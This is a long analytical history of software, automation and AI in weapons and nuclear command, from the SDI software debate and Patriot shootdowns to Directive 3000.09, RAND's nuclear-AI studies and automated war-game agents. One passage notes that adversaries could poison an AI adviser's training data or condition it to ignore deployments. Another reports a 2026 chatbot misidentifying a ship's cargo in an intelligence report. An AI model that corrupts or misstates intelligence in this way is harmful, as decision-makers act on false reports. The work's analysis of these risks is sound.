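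He expected little from AI either. The rule-based programs of the time imitated the rules of thumb that experts said they used, and programmers added a new rule whenever they found a case the old ones missed. "One never knows when the program will fail," he wrote.

The Eastport Study Group, the panel David Parnas had left, gave the official answer to his criticism in *Summer Study 1985* (1985). It agreed that a full test was impossible and called battle management the "paramount" problem. It also criticized contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and leaving the software for later, at under 5% of the cost. But it thought the software was feasible if the parts of the system depended less on one another. Tight coordination, which would keep two weapons from shooting at the same target, would improve performance by only about 20%. Without it, engineers could test small groups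 of satellites and infer how the whole system would perform, much as they inferred the reliability of a missile force from tests of single missiles.

That inference works only if failures are independent. Loose coordination can stop a fault from spreading between battle stations, but stations that run the same program still share its faults. Suppose 100 stations each have a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, about 90 will work. If they all run the same program, and an unexpected decoy has a 10% chance of defeating it, there is a 10% chance that none will work. An average of 90 stations work in both cases, and tests against familiar decoys would not reveal the difference.

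In a letter, the AI pioneer John McCarthy (1985) accused the critics of speaking beyond their competence to support a political cause. *Statement on SDI* (1985), a draft from his files, adds that no principle of computer science prevents people from writing 10 million or 100 million correct lines of code. It cites AT&T's telephone switching program, which had nearly 50 million lines. The example is a good reply to the claim that size alone made the job impossible, but it does not answer Parnas, because AT&T could watch its program handle real calls every day and fix what went wrong.

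Congress's Office of Technology Assessment largely sided with the skeptics. Its report *SDI* (1988) found a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. The government never built the full system, so it was never tested in war and the dispute was not settled that way. Parnas's main point was that the software could not be trusted, and he had the better argument on that, though he could not show that it would fail.

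### Normal accidents and high reliability

Meanwhile, two groups of social scientists were arguing about whether any organization can run a dangerous technology safely for long. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that operators neither expect nor see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another too fast for anyone to intervene. Backup devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact and may encourage people to take more risks.

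A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that seemed to do dangerous work with few serious accidents. They found leaders who put safety first, overlapping checks, constant training, junior staff with authority to stop an operation, and a habit of learning from mistakes. Their work became known as high-reliability theory.

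Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear weapons because they looked like a hard case for Perrow's theory. There had been no accidental war or nuclear explosion, and the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful. Sagan used declassified records and interviews to look for the near misses that each theory would predict.

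The Limits of Safety, Scott Sagan's 1993 book, documents many close calls with nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at Volk Field in Wisconsin turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off, and an officer stopped them by driving onto the runway. A few days later, radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape of a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they reported to NORAD that Florida was under attack. Test data also caused NORAD's false alarm of November 1979, 17 years later.

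Redundancy caused some of the danger. SAC kept an armed bomber flying near the warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if communications failed, its crew could report whether the radar was still standing. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off but did not set off a nuclear explosion, which could have destroyed the radar, its communications link and the bomber. Losing all three at once would have looked much like the start of a Soviet attack to an officer in Colorado.

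Sagan also found that organizations learned poorly from these events. Commanders had reasons to protect their units' reputations, and they tended to blame an operator or a cheap part instead of the design. The National Security Archive notes that he made the same criticism of the explanations for the 1979 and 1980 false alarms. He had expected the safety record to support high reliability theory, but he concluded that Perrow's theory fit the evidence better.

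La Porte replied that the Berkeley group had never claimed to have found a recipe for perfect safety, and that the two theories were compatible. He had a point, because a near miss is evidence both of a dangerous system and of a safeguard that worked, and counting near misses cannot show which matters more. Sagan's strongest evidence is that in the Volk Field and Thule cases, equipment meant to make the country safer created the danger, so adding more of it would not have been an obvious remedy.

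## Autonomous conventional weapons and human judgment, 1988 to 2026

The officers who dismissed NORAD's false alarms could compare the faulty displays with data straight from the sensors, and their job was only to assess the warning. Air-defense crews on ships and in missile batteries assess warnings and also fire the weapons. By the 1980s, computers were finding, tracking and labeling these crews' targets, and a crew that waited too long could lose its ship. Mistakes with these weapons kill far fewer people than a nuclear war would, but they have happened often enough for researchers to study.

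### The Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off for Dubai and flew toward the ship. The flight had left from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used.

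Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, compared the Aegis recordings with what the crew remembered:

| | Aegis data | What some of the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing, at about 12,000 feet when the ship fired | Descending toward the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Faster, and increasing |
| Identification code | Civilian | A code used by Iranian F-14 fighters |

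Aegis had all three points right. The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left the identification equipment aimed at the airport. The large displays did not show altitude, so sailors had to read it from small screens and work out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty suspected that stress had led some of the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected.

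The crew of the Vincennes would have done better to trust the computer's data more, though people sometimes cite the incident as a case of too much trust in a computer.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The opposite kind of error occurred with the Army's Patriot air-defense system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a CNAS report, describes two cases. In March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that aircraft use to identify themselves to friendly radars, should have exposed the mistake but failed. The battery was in a semi-autonomous mode, so a person had to approve the shot. The operator accepted the computer's label and did so. A British board of inquiry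 found that the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On April 2 one battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, but it was in auto-fire mode, so the switch caused it to fire. The Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why it homed in on that aircraft.

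The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that IFF had "performed very poorly," a problem already seen in many exercises. An Army investigation criticized Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question." The two shootdowns made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion, a rate the Army's investigators called unacceptable. Yet errors were rare compared with the opportunities for them. The board estimated that, with 60 batteries deployed and 41,000 allied sorties, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could lead to a shootdown.

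Automation bias can be a reasonable habit for an individual operator. Suppose that of 100 objects a Patriot labels as missiles, 99 are missiles and one is a friendly aircraft. An operator who approves every shot makes one mistake. A skeptical operator who spares the aircraft but rejects 5% of the real missiles lets about five through, and any of them could kill the operator's own unit. With a minute to decide and no other source of information, an operator usually does better to approve, so the approval is almost worthless as a safeguard.

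Human approvers therefore help only if they have information the machine lacks and time to use it. The officers at NORAD had both. The crew that shot down the Tornado had neither, and the crew of the Vincennes had additional information, but it was wrong.

### How much damage before someone stops it

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz 2015) began a CNAS series on these weapons. Paul Scharre had earlier led the Pentagon group that drafted the department's policy on autonomous weapons. In his 2016 report, which the MacArthur Foundation supported, he set aside law and ethics, assumed that the weapons usually worked, and asked what would happen when they failed.

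His main measure is damage potential, the harm a faulty weapon could do before a person could correct it. This depends on the weapon's explosive power, how quickly it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long the fault goes uncorrected. A drone that carries eight missiles and fires one at a wrong target every 15 minutes (invented figures) will have fired two if someone stops it after half an hour, and all eight after two hours.

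Scharre compares four weapons that could use the same sensor and software to find enemy radars. Two of them are hypothetical.

| Weapon | Who selects the radar | Time in the air | Wrong targets before a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A person, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy loitering munition | The weapon | Over 2.5 hours | One for each Harpy already in the air |
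| Semi-autonomous drone | A person, for each attack | Many hours | One |
| Fully autonomous drone | The drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

The software error is the same in every row, but the rows differ in how long the weapon can search and how many times it can shoot before a person has to make another decision.

His second concern is that identical weapons share identical faults, the same problem that missile-defense stations running one program would have had. In an invented example, 1,000 human crews each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per day of attacking a friendly target, so they make about 30 mistakes over a 30-day war. A force of 1,000 autonomous weapons shares a fault that has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of making them all attack friendly targets at once. The weapons would average three mistakes per war, a tenth of the human figure, but 99.7%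 of wars would have none and the rest would have a thousand or more. A military that judged the weapons by experience would probably conclude that they were perfectly safe.

Opposing systems can also react to each other faster than people can follow. Scharre's example is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. American regulators traced it to an automated program that completed in 20 minutes a sale that would normally have taken hours, and to high-speed trading programs that reacted to it. Other researchers dispute that account, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Most analyses agree, however, that automated trading made the fall worse. Exchanges now halt trading when prices drop too fast, but in a war nobody has the authority to halt both sides.

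The danger of inadvertent escalation is greatest before a war starts. Operators cannot recover a Harpy after launch, so launching one is already a decision to attack something. But a government could send a reusable autonomous drone to patrol a tense border, and the drone might then fire the first shot.

Scharre concludes that militaries should keep a person in the loop wherever they can. The Patriot cases seem to count against this, since both batteries had operators. He replies that although the operators did not prevent the errors, people stopped the batteries from repeating them. His reply is only partly convincing, because the second shootdown came after the Army had intervened. It does show that a person who fails to prevent the first mistaken shot can still prevent later ones.

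In his other example, chess, he thought teams of people and computers played better than either alone, except in games that allowed only 30 to 60 seconds for a move. He expected that time limit to lengthen as computers improved. The minute a Patriot crew has to decide is already close to it.

### Directive 3000.09

American policy on these weapons dates from November 2012, when Ashton Carter issued it as deputy secretary of defense, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Carter had helped edit Brookings' 1987 book on nuclear operations. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which revised the policy, calls a weapon autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from a person. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

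Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." That wording did not change in 2023, as CNAS (2023) pointed out in an annotated copy. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", but it attaches several practical requirements:

- Controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. A Patriot that fired when its operator only meant to get it ready would fail this test.
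- A weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for more input.
- Developers must test it under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- Operators must have training in what the system can and cannot do.

The directive does not require a person to approve each target. It sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum error rate, and it does not require an approver to have information from a separate source. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the original.

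The directive does not ban any type of weapon either, although Lawfare found that many people inside and outside the Pentagon thought it did. It requires some autonomous weapons to pass an extra review by three senior officials before development and another before use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other equipment. These exemptions appear to cover a Patriot battery in either of its 2003 modes. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

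The policy binds only the Defense Department. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic notes that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

### Suppliers and the Pentagon in 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 prioritized rapid adoption and called for contracts that let the department use AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and argued current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons. The Pentagon responded by blacklisting the company as a supply chain risk, as The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* recounts.

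On June 5, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to limited waivers.

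This dispute is a version of the always/never dilemma of nuclear command, now involving a supplier. The White House sees a company's power to switch off a model as a way for a weapon to fail when a commander needs it. Anthropic saw limits on use as a safeguard against relying on a machine that might choose wrongly. The government has a good argument that elected leaders, not a contractor, should decide how to fight. Whether the model is reliable enough is a separate technical question, and it is just as important after the company has lost its veto.

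The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered yearly reviews after that. Public sources do not make clear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had questioned whether 90 days left enough time to analyze the risk to American troops. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into an attack that would make the United States lose access to foreign bases.

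Congress has been working on its own rules. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, reported that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep people in authority over lethal force. The Pentagon is reorganizing to use more autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. In December, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the command's planners had received deadlines.

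### Fewer errors or firmer limits

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2015 that military robots could reduce civilian casualties and that a ban would be premature. Machines do not panic or seek revenge, and Scharre credits precision-guided weapons with greatly reducing civilian deaths. The Vincennes is probably the best historical case for this view. A program that refused to fire at a climbing aircraft transmitting a civilian code would have saved 290 people, though an enemy who learned the rule could have sent a bomber that did the same.

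A different argument for autonomy is that rivals will not wait. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, that operating one small attack drone can take three to six people, and that Russia is already using a fully autonomous model. It proposes faster adoption and a broader definition of a weapon under Directive 3000.09, which would include targeting software that chooses what to strike, even if it runs on a server far from any drone. This would close a gap, because a review of each drone could miss the program that sends hundreds of them to the wrong place. But the evidence from Ukraine concerns military effectiveness and shows little about civilian harm.

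Supporters of binding limits think commanders will interpret a word like "appropriate" loosely under pressure. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and to restrict the rest. During the 1999 air war over Kosovo, an American airman steering a missile toward a suspected radar site saw the outline of a church and diverted the missile into a field three seconds before impact. A weapon following coordinates would have hit the church. A better program might have recognized the building, but only if its designers had thought to include churches.

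Arkin's case rests mostly on average error rates, while the case for limits rests on rare disasters and on who is accountable for a killing. Both could be right, as in the example of the 1,000 weapons with a shared fault. The Army's C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases, suggests one compromise. Its software blocks fire near friendly aircraft, and a person must still confirm each target, so either can prevent a shot. Like requiring two warning sensors to agree, this reduces wrongful attacks but misses more real threats.

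A treaty would be difficult to verify. The semi-autonomous and autonomous drones in Scharre's table could be the same aircraft with one approval step removed from the software, and an inspector could not tell them apart from the outside. Limits on how long a weapon may search, how large an area it may cover and whether it may attack people would be somewhat easier to check, at least after the weapon had been used in battle.

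## AI in nuclear warning and crisis advice, 2018 to 2026

No nuclear-armed state has announced plans to let AI launch its weapons. Most researchers have worried more about AI that would help people decide by finding an enemy's missiles, interpreting warning data or advising a leader during a crisis. The RAND paper *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) considered how such systems might affect deterrence by 2040.

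### Workshops and camps

RAND held three workshops for the study in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants. The workshop in Santa Monica worked through imagined futures, including one in which Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw. In San Francisco, AI researchers met weapons experts from the national laboratories. Officials and policy analysts in Arlington then discussed what governments could do about the problems raised at the other two workshops.

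At a meeting in San Francisco, one group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could find the missiles a country relies on for retaliation. A second group, which included a prominent machine-learning researcher, disagreed because it thought the country could fool the software.

Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps. "Complacents" thought nuclear war was too complicated, and the data too poor, for AI to change much. "Alarmists" thought AI could upset the nuclear balance and wanted to keep it out of nuclear decisions. "Subversionists" expected adversaries to trick whatever systems a country built, which could be good or bad for stability. Complacents were probably more common among AI engineers in general than among those at the workshops, who were unusually interested in safety. Geist and Lohn set aside superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable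 than people, reasoning that it would save or destroy humanity whatever happened to nuclear strategy.

### Finding mobile missiles

Russia and China put many missiles on mobile launchers to make them harder to find and destroy. AI could search satellite and drone images much faster than people can, but a launcher keeps moving after the last sighting. At an illustrative speed of 30 kilometers an hour in any direction, it could be anywhere in an area of about 79 square kilometers after ten minutes, compared with about 3 square kilometers after two minutes.

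RAND's model included this delay. To be confident of destroying one launcher, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads from submarine-launched missiles with a ten-minute flight, or five 100-kiloton warheads. One or two nuclear cruise missiles would be enough if the attacker fired them from close by. Better image recognition alone would not give an attacker this confidence.

Destroying every launcher is harder still. If a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, there is about a 63% chance that at least one survives. For a 95% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95% against each launcher. But the country would be alarmed long before the attacker reached that rate. If it came to believe that the rate had risen from 30% to 90%, it would expect to keep 10 launchers instead of 70, and might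 start planning to launch on warning.

This gap between what an attacker needs and what a defender fears supports the paper's main argument, that a capability can be destabilizing if rivals believe in it, even if it would fail in a war. The paper also argues that a system that nearly worked might be more dangerous than one that fully worked. Its best evidence is Russia's decision to invest again in large missiles in fixed silos, which Russia would probably have to launch during an attack to avoid losing them. The paper attributes this decision partly to Russian fears that the United States could threaten its mobile missiles. The decision shows how beliefs can change a country's forces, but it is weaker evidence about AI because Russia was worried about American weapons and sensors in general.

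In the model, the attacking weapons would have to be close to the launchers, so governments could reduce the risk by agreeing to keep such weapons out of range. They could check compliance without inspecting software.

SIPRI examined these ideas with a wider range of experts, including Russian and Chinese contributors, in three volumes on AI and nuclear risk published between 2019 and 2020. The volumes covered Europe and North America, East Asia, and South Asia. In the final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), Vincent Boulanin and colleagues also concluded that a state might take destabilizing steps merely because it believed a rival's AI could defeat its retaliatory forces. They thought AI was unlikely to trigger the use of nuclear weapons without existing tensions and misread signals.

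Edward Geist returned to the missile-hunting problem in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) and sided more clearly with the subversionists. AI can help a country hide its forces as well as find an enemy's, and Geist imagined "fog-of-war machines" that would help plan deceptions. In an invented example, a country has 100 launchers and 900 decoys, and an attacker has 300 warheads, each able to destroy one target:

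| Attacker's ability to tell them apart | Launchers destroyed, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| AI rejects 90% of decoys and, by mistake, 5% of launchers | 95 |
| Same AI against better decoys, of which it rejects only 50% | 52 |

Better decoys restore much of the second-strike capability that better recognition took away. But neither side can be sure whether decoys or recognition have the advantage until a war starts, and a country that gets good at misleading its rival's sensors has a harder time reassuring that rival in a crisis.

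### The trusted adviser

The 2018 paper's other example was an AI system that advises people on whether to escalate but has no connection to the missiles. Geist and Lohn thought that by 2040 AI might play parts of a military war game better than any human. If it did, they expected commanders to value its suggestions at least as highly as those of human advisers. They pointed to DeepMind, an AI company whose program had beaten the world champion at Go. DeepMind was then working on StarCraft, a computer game in which players manage both armies and supplies.

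Nuclear war differs from these games in two ways that make the advice less trustworthy. Nobody has fought a nuclear exchange, so developers have no real examples for training, though human advisers have the same problem. An enemy will also try to make the system fail. It could break into the computers, plant false examples in the training data or set a misleading precedent through its own behavior. For example, a country might send its launchers into the field every spring until the software learned to ignore the deployments. Merely believing it had fooled the software might make that country more willing to attack.

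Part of RAND's forecast came true early. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the Grandmaster league in StarCraft II in 2019, and researchers have since put language models in charge of countries in simulated crises. In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces said AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball. The commander was talking about analyzing large amounts of data, not about advice on escalation. *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* (Calabria, 2026) returned to RAND's forecast and described AI as "seeping steadily into strategic nuclear affairs".

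RAND researchers expected people to trust AI once it had proved itself in war games. But they warned that people who relied on AI for driving directions and simple emails might become too confident in it for much harder tasks. The case that came closest to causing a crisis in 2026 involved an analyst using a chatbot for ordinary office work.

### Pledges of human control

At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported some form of human control over nuclear use:

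| State | Commitment |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France | A joint paper for the 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| China | In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | It endorsed the blueprint from a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, which includes similar wording to the 2022 paper |

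These are political statements with no inspections or penalties. The Asia Research Institute's *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t* proposed turning the Biden–Xi statement into a pact. Russia would have to join, and until January 2025 it refused to discuss any measures to reduce nuclear risk, including on AI, unless the talks also covered Ukraine.

A pledge about launch covers only part of nuclear command. American doctrine divides nuclear command into monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, directing forces and managing them. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a presentation to a conference of the Pugwash disarmament movement, Lin (2025) pointed out that different functions call for different uses of AI, and that adding AI does not necessarily make any of them better or worse. A president could keep the pledge by personally giving the launch order while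 relying on one program to identify objects as missiles, another to estimate where they will land, and a third to draft the options.

The American, British and French wording is better because it also covers actions that inform the decision. But like the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, it doesn't require that the person deciding have separate information or enough time to disagree. Detailed rules could fill that gap, but *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) reports Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, as saying that the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command, as far as his organization could tell.

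### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the episode on CNN in September, based on the accounts of four unnamed people familiar with it.

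*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which apparently made it look like any other report.

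The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. According to the CNN text in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials whom CNN did not name looked more closely at the report only just before the planned operation and discovered the chatbot's mistake. They called the operation off.

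CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying and, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes, did not say where it was going. The published accounts do not identify the chatbot or explain why officials rechecked the intelligence. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. One source said the report "almost started a war". That claim is harder to judge than the rest of the story because, although boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, nobody knows how China would have responded.

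The officers who dismissed NORAD's false alarms in 1979 and 1980 had direct lines to the sensors and began checking the warnings within minutes. CNN found no single standard for checking AI-generated information across the American military and intelligence agencies. The usual format of an intelligence report gives readers some reason to think an analyst has weighed the evidence. That reason largely disappears once software can write reports in the same format by itself, but readers may not know this.

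*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cited the incident to show the limits of keeping a human in the loop. People had asked for the analysis, circulated it and prepared to act on it. But people also stopped the operation, so the case is better evidence for checking early than for abandoning human checks.

None of the nuclear pledges would have applied, because the operation did not involve American nuclear weapons. SIPRI's Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer had warned in 2025 that using AI in conventional operations could also raise the risk of nuclear escalation. A pledge limited to nuclear command would not cover those uses, even if they could lead to a crisis between two nuclear-armed states.

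### Whether AI could slow a crisis

The 2018 paper also described how AI could make nuclear war less likely. More reliable warning would reduce the risk of launching on a false alarm. Better intelligence would make it harder to prepare an attack in secret, and governments that felt safer might keep smaller arsenals. In the most optimistic version, a country would share its AI adviser with its rival so that each side knew what the other would treat as a threat. The rival could also use the program to find out exactly how far it could go. The workshop participants expected the greatest risk soon after a new capability appeared, before people understood its limits.

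AI could also give leaders more time. If a missile takes 15 minutes to arrive and AI cuts the time needed to interpret the data from ten minutes to two, leaders have 13 minutes to decide instead of five. But commanders could use the saved time to prepare a faster launch. Kimball warned in July 2026 that the speed AI makes possible could weaken human oversight of both nuclear decisions and the plans behind them. American nuclear commanders have emphasized the benefits more. In 2024 one said that AI provided "decision advantage" and improved deterrence.

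Fewer false alarms would help only if people kept checking the remaining alarms. Suppose AI cuts the false alarms in the earlier example from about 100 for every real attack to 10. If officers then act wrongly on 10% of false alarms instead of 1%, the number of wrong actions stays the same. Automation bias makes such a change possible. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) also noted that peacetime data differ from crisis data. A warning program could therefore have an excellent peacetime record and still misread the unusual movements of a frightened enemy.

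Herbert Lin and the psychologist Paul Slovic doubted that even accurate information would be enough. Their article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), described a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants imagined a winnable ground war with Iran and a nuclear strike on a city that would end it sooner, with no more American troop deaths. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the ground war, and 27.6% did when it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin attributed the small difference to psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims.

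The participants then saw both nuclear options together. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1%, but total support for a nuclear strike rose to 40%, because the smaller strike now looked moderate. An AI adviser could therefore influence a decision through the options it lists, even if every casualty estimate is correct and it recommends nothing. Kennedy's advisers faced a similar problem in 1962, when the Air Force's existing plans limited his choices. The experiment tested members of the public and did not involve AI, so it shows a weakness that an AI adviser could exploit but doesn't measure how often one would.

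Slovic and Lin also imagined a military exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, and a worried official sees this as possible preparation for an attack. Even without an error, detecting such movements sooner could speed up the spiral of fear that Schelling described.

In June 2026, Peter W. Singer argued in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that AI would not start a nuclear war anytime soon and that fear of it doing so distracted people from more realistic threats. The ship incident, which became public three months later, fits that view fairly well. The case for AI as a stabilizing force is strongest for warning systems that combine independent sensors and have been tested for years, and much weaker for a general-purpose chatbot that an analyst can use in a report without telling its readers.

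The Institute for Security and Technology, a California nonprofit, has studied the risks of AI in nuclear command and has also proposed a way to slow a crisis without using AI. Its CATALINK project would give the leaders of nuclear-armed states a simple, secure way to exchange messages when ordinary networks fail. A leader could use it to ask why the other side's launchers were moving. Even if the answer were a lie, the exchange would give both governments a reason to wait.

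## Machines as players in war games, from the 1980s to 2026

Researchers have to simulate a nuclear war to study how a machine would advise a leader in one. Around 1980, RAND began replacing the players in its war games with computer programs, at first to improve the games rather than to test the machines.

### RAND's automated players

In 1979 the Defense Department asked for new ways to analyze nuclear strategy because it thought much of the existing work was shallow. Analysts often studied a missile exchange by itself. A war game could place the exchange inside a larger war, with allies, practical constraints on the forces, and leaders who misread each other. But *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) described games played by people as slow, undisciplined, limited to one scenario and "unreproducible".

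Paul Davis, who directed the program, wrote in *Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming* (1984) that one game reveals little about policy, because nobody knows what would have happened if someone else had played the president. RAND therefore wrote a Red Agent to play the Soviet Union, a Blue Agent to play the United States, a third program to make decisions for other countries, and a fourth to calculate the results of battles. People could still take over any of these roles. Levin and Builder wrote in *New Methods for Strategic Analysis* (1982) that the machine players also made the reasons for their moves explicit, so that other analysts could dispute them.

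The first Red Agent, which RAND demonstrated in January 1981, did not yet meet that standard. It described any situation by its position on 15 scales, such as the location and level of the conflict. RAND had stored a suitable action for each of a small number of situations, and the program took the action stored for the closest match.

The choice depended heavily on how the programmers weighted the scales. Suppose there are only two scales, the level of fighting and the threat to the homeland, and the current situation scores 6 and 2. One stored case, scored 5 and 5, is paired with sending reinforcements. Another, scored 9 and 2, is paired with a nuclear strike. The distances are about 3.2 and 3, so the second case is closer and the program launches the strike. If the programmers count the second scale at half weight, the first distance falls to about 1.8 and the program sends reinforcements.

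Later agents used if-then rules in a language close to English. One rule told a Red Agent to treat NATO mobilization as a warning of conventional war in Europe. The agent chose its moves in this way:

1. It checks whether its current war plan is working. If so, it carries on.
2. If the plan is failing, it reassesses the situation and may revise its assumptions about its opponent, other countries and the course of the fighting.
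3. Its rules on escalation, objectives and strategy narrow a set of plans, which human analysts wrote in advance, to one candidate.
4. It tests the candidate in a game within the game, against its own model of the Blue Agent.
5. If the plan succeeds there, the agent adopts it. If not, it looks for another, changing its strategy first, then its objectives, and its limits on escalation last.

The agent could be wrong about Blue, as RAND intended, which made it a more realistic opponent than the one in a payoff table. It usually followed a standing plan, like the organizations in Allison's second model, and reconsidered its goals only when the plan broke down.

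RAND also wrote rival versions of each leader, called "Ivans" and "Sams", because specialists disagreed about how the real ones would behave. *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) describes how an analyst wrote a short essay on an Ivan's world view and temperament, filled in a checklist on matters such as willingness to use nuclear weapons, and then turned this picture into rules. Analysts could run the same war against several Ivans without first agreeing on which was right. They still had to guess at Soviet intentions, but the method made their guesses explicit.

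The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued in a 1965 RAND paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, that much human thinking does not consist of following explicit rules. Davis was far more enthusiastic about AI, but he acknowledged that his program had no true experts to copy, because nobody had fought a nuclear war or a modern war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. In 1984 the agents also had too few rules and war plans.

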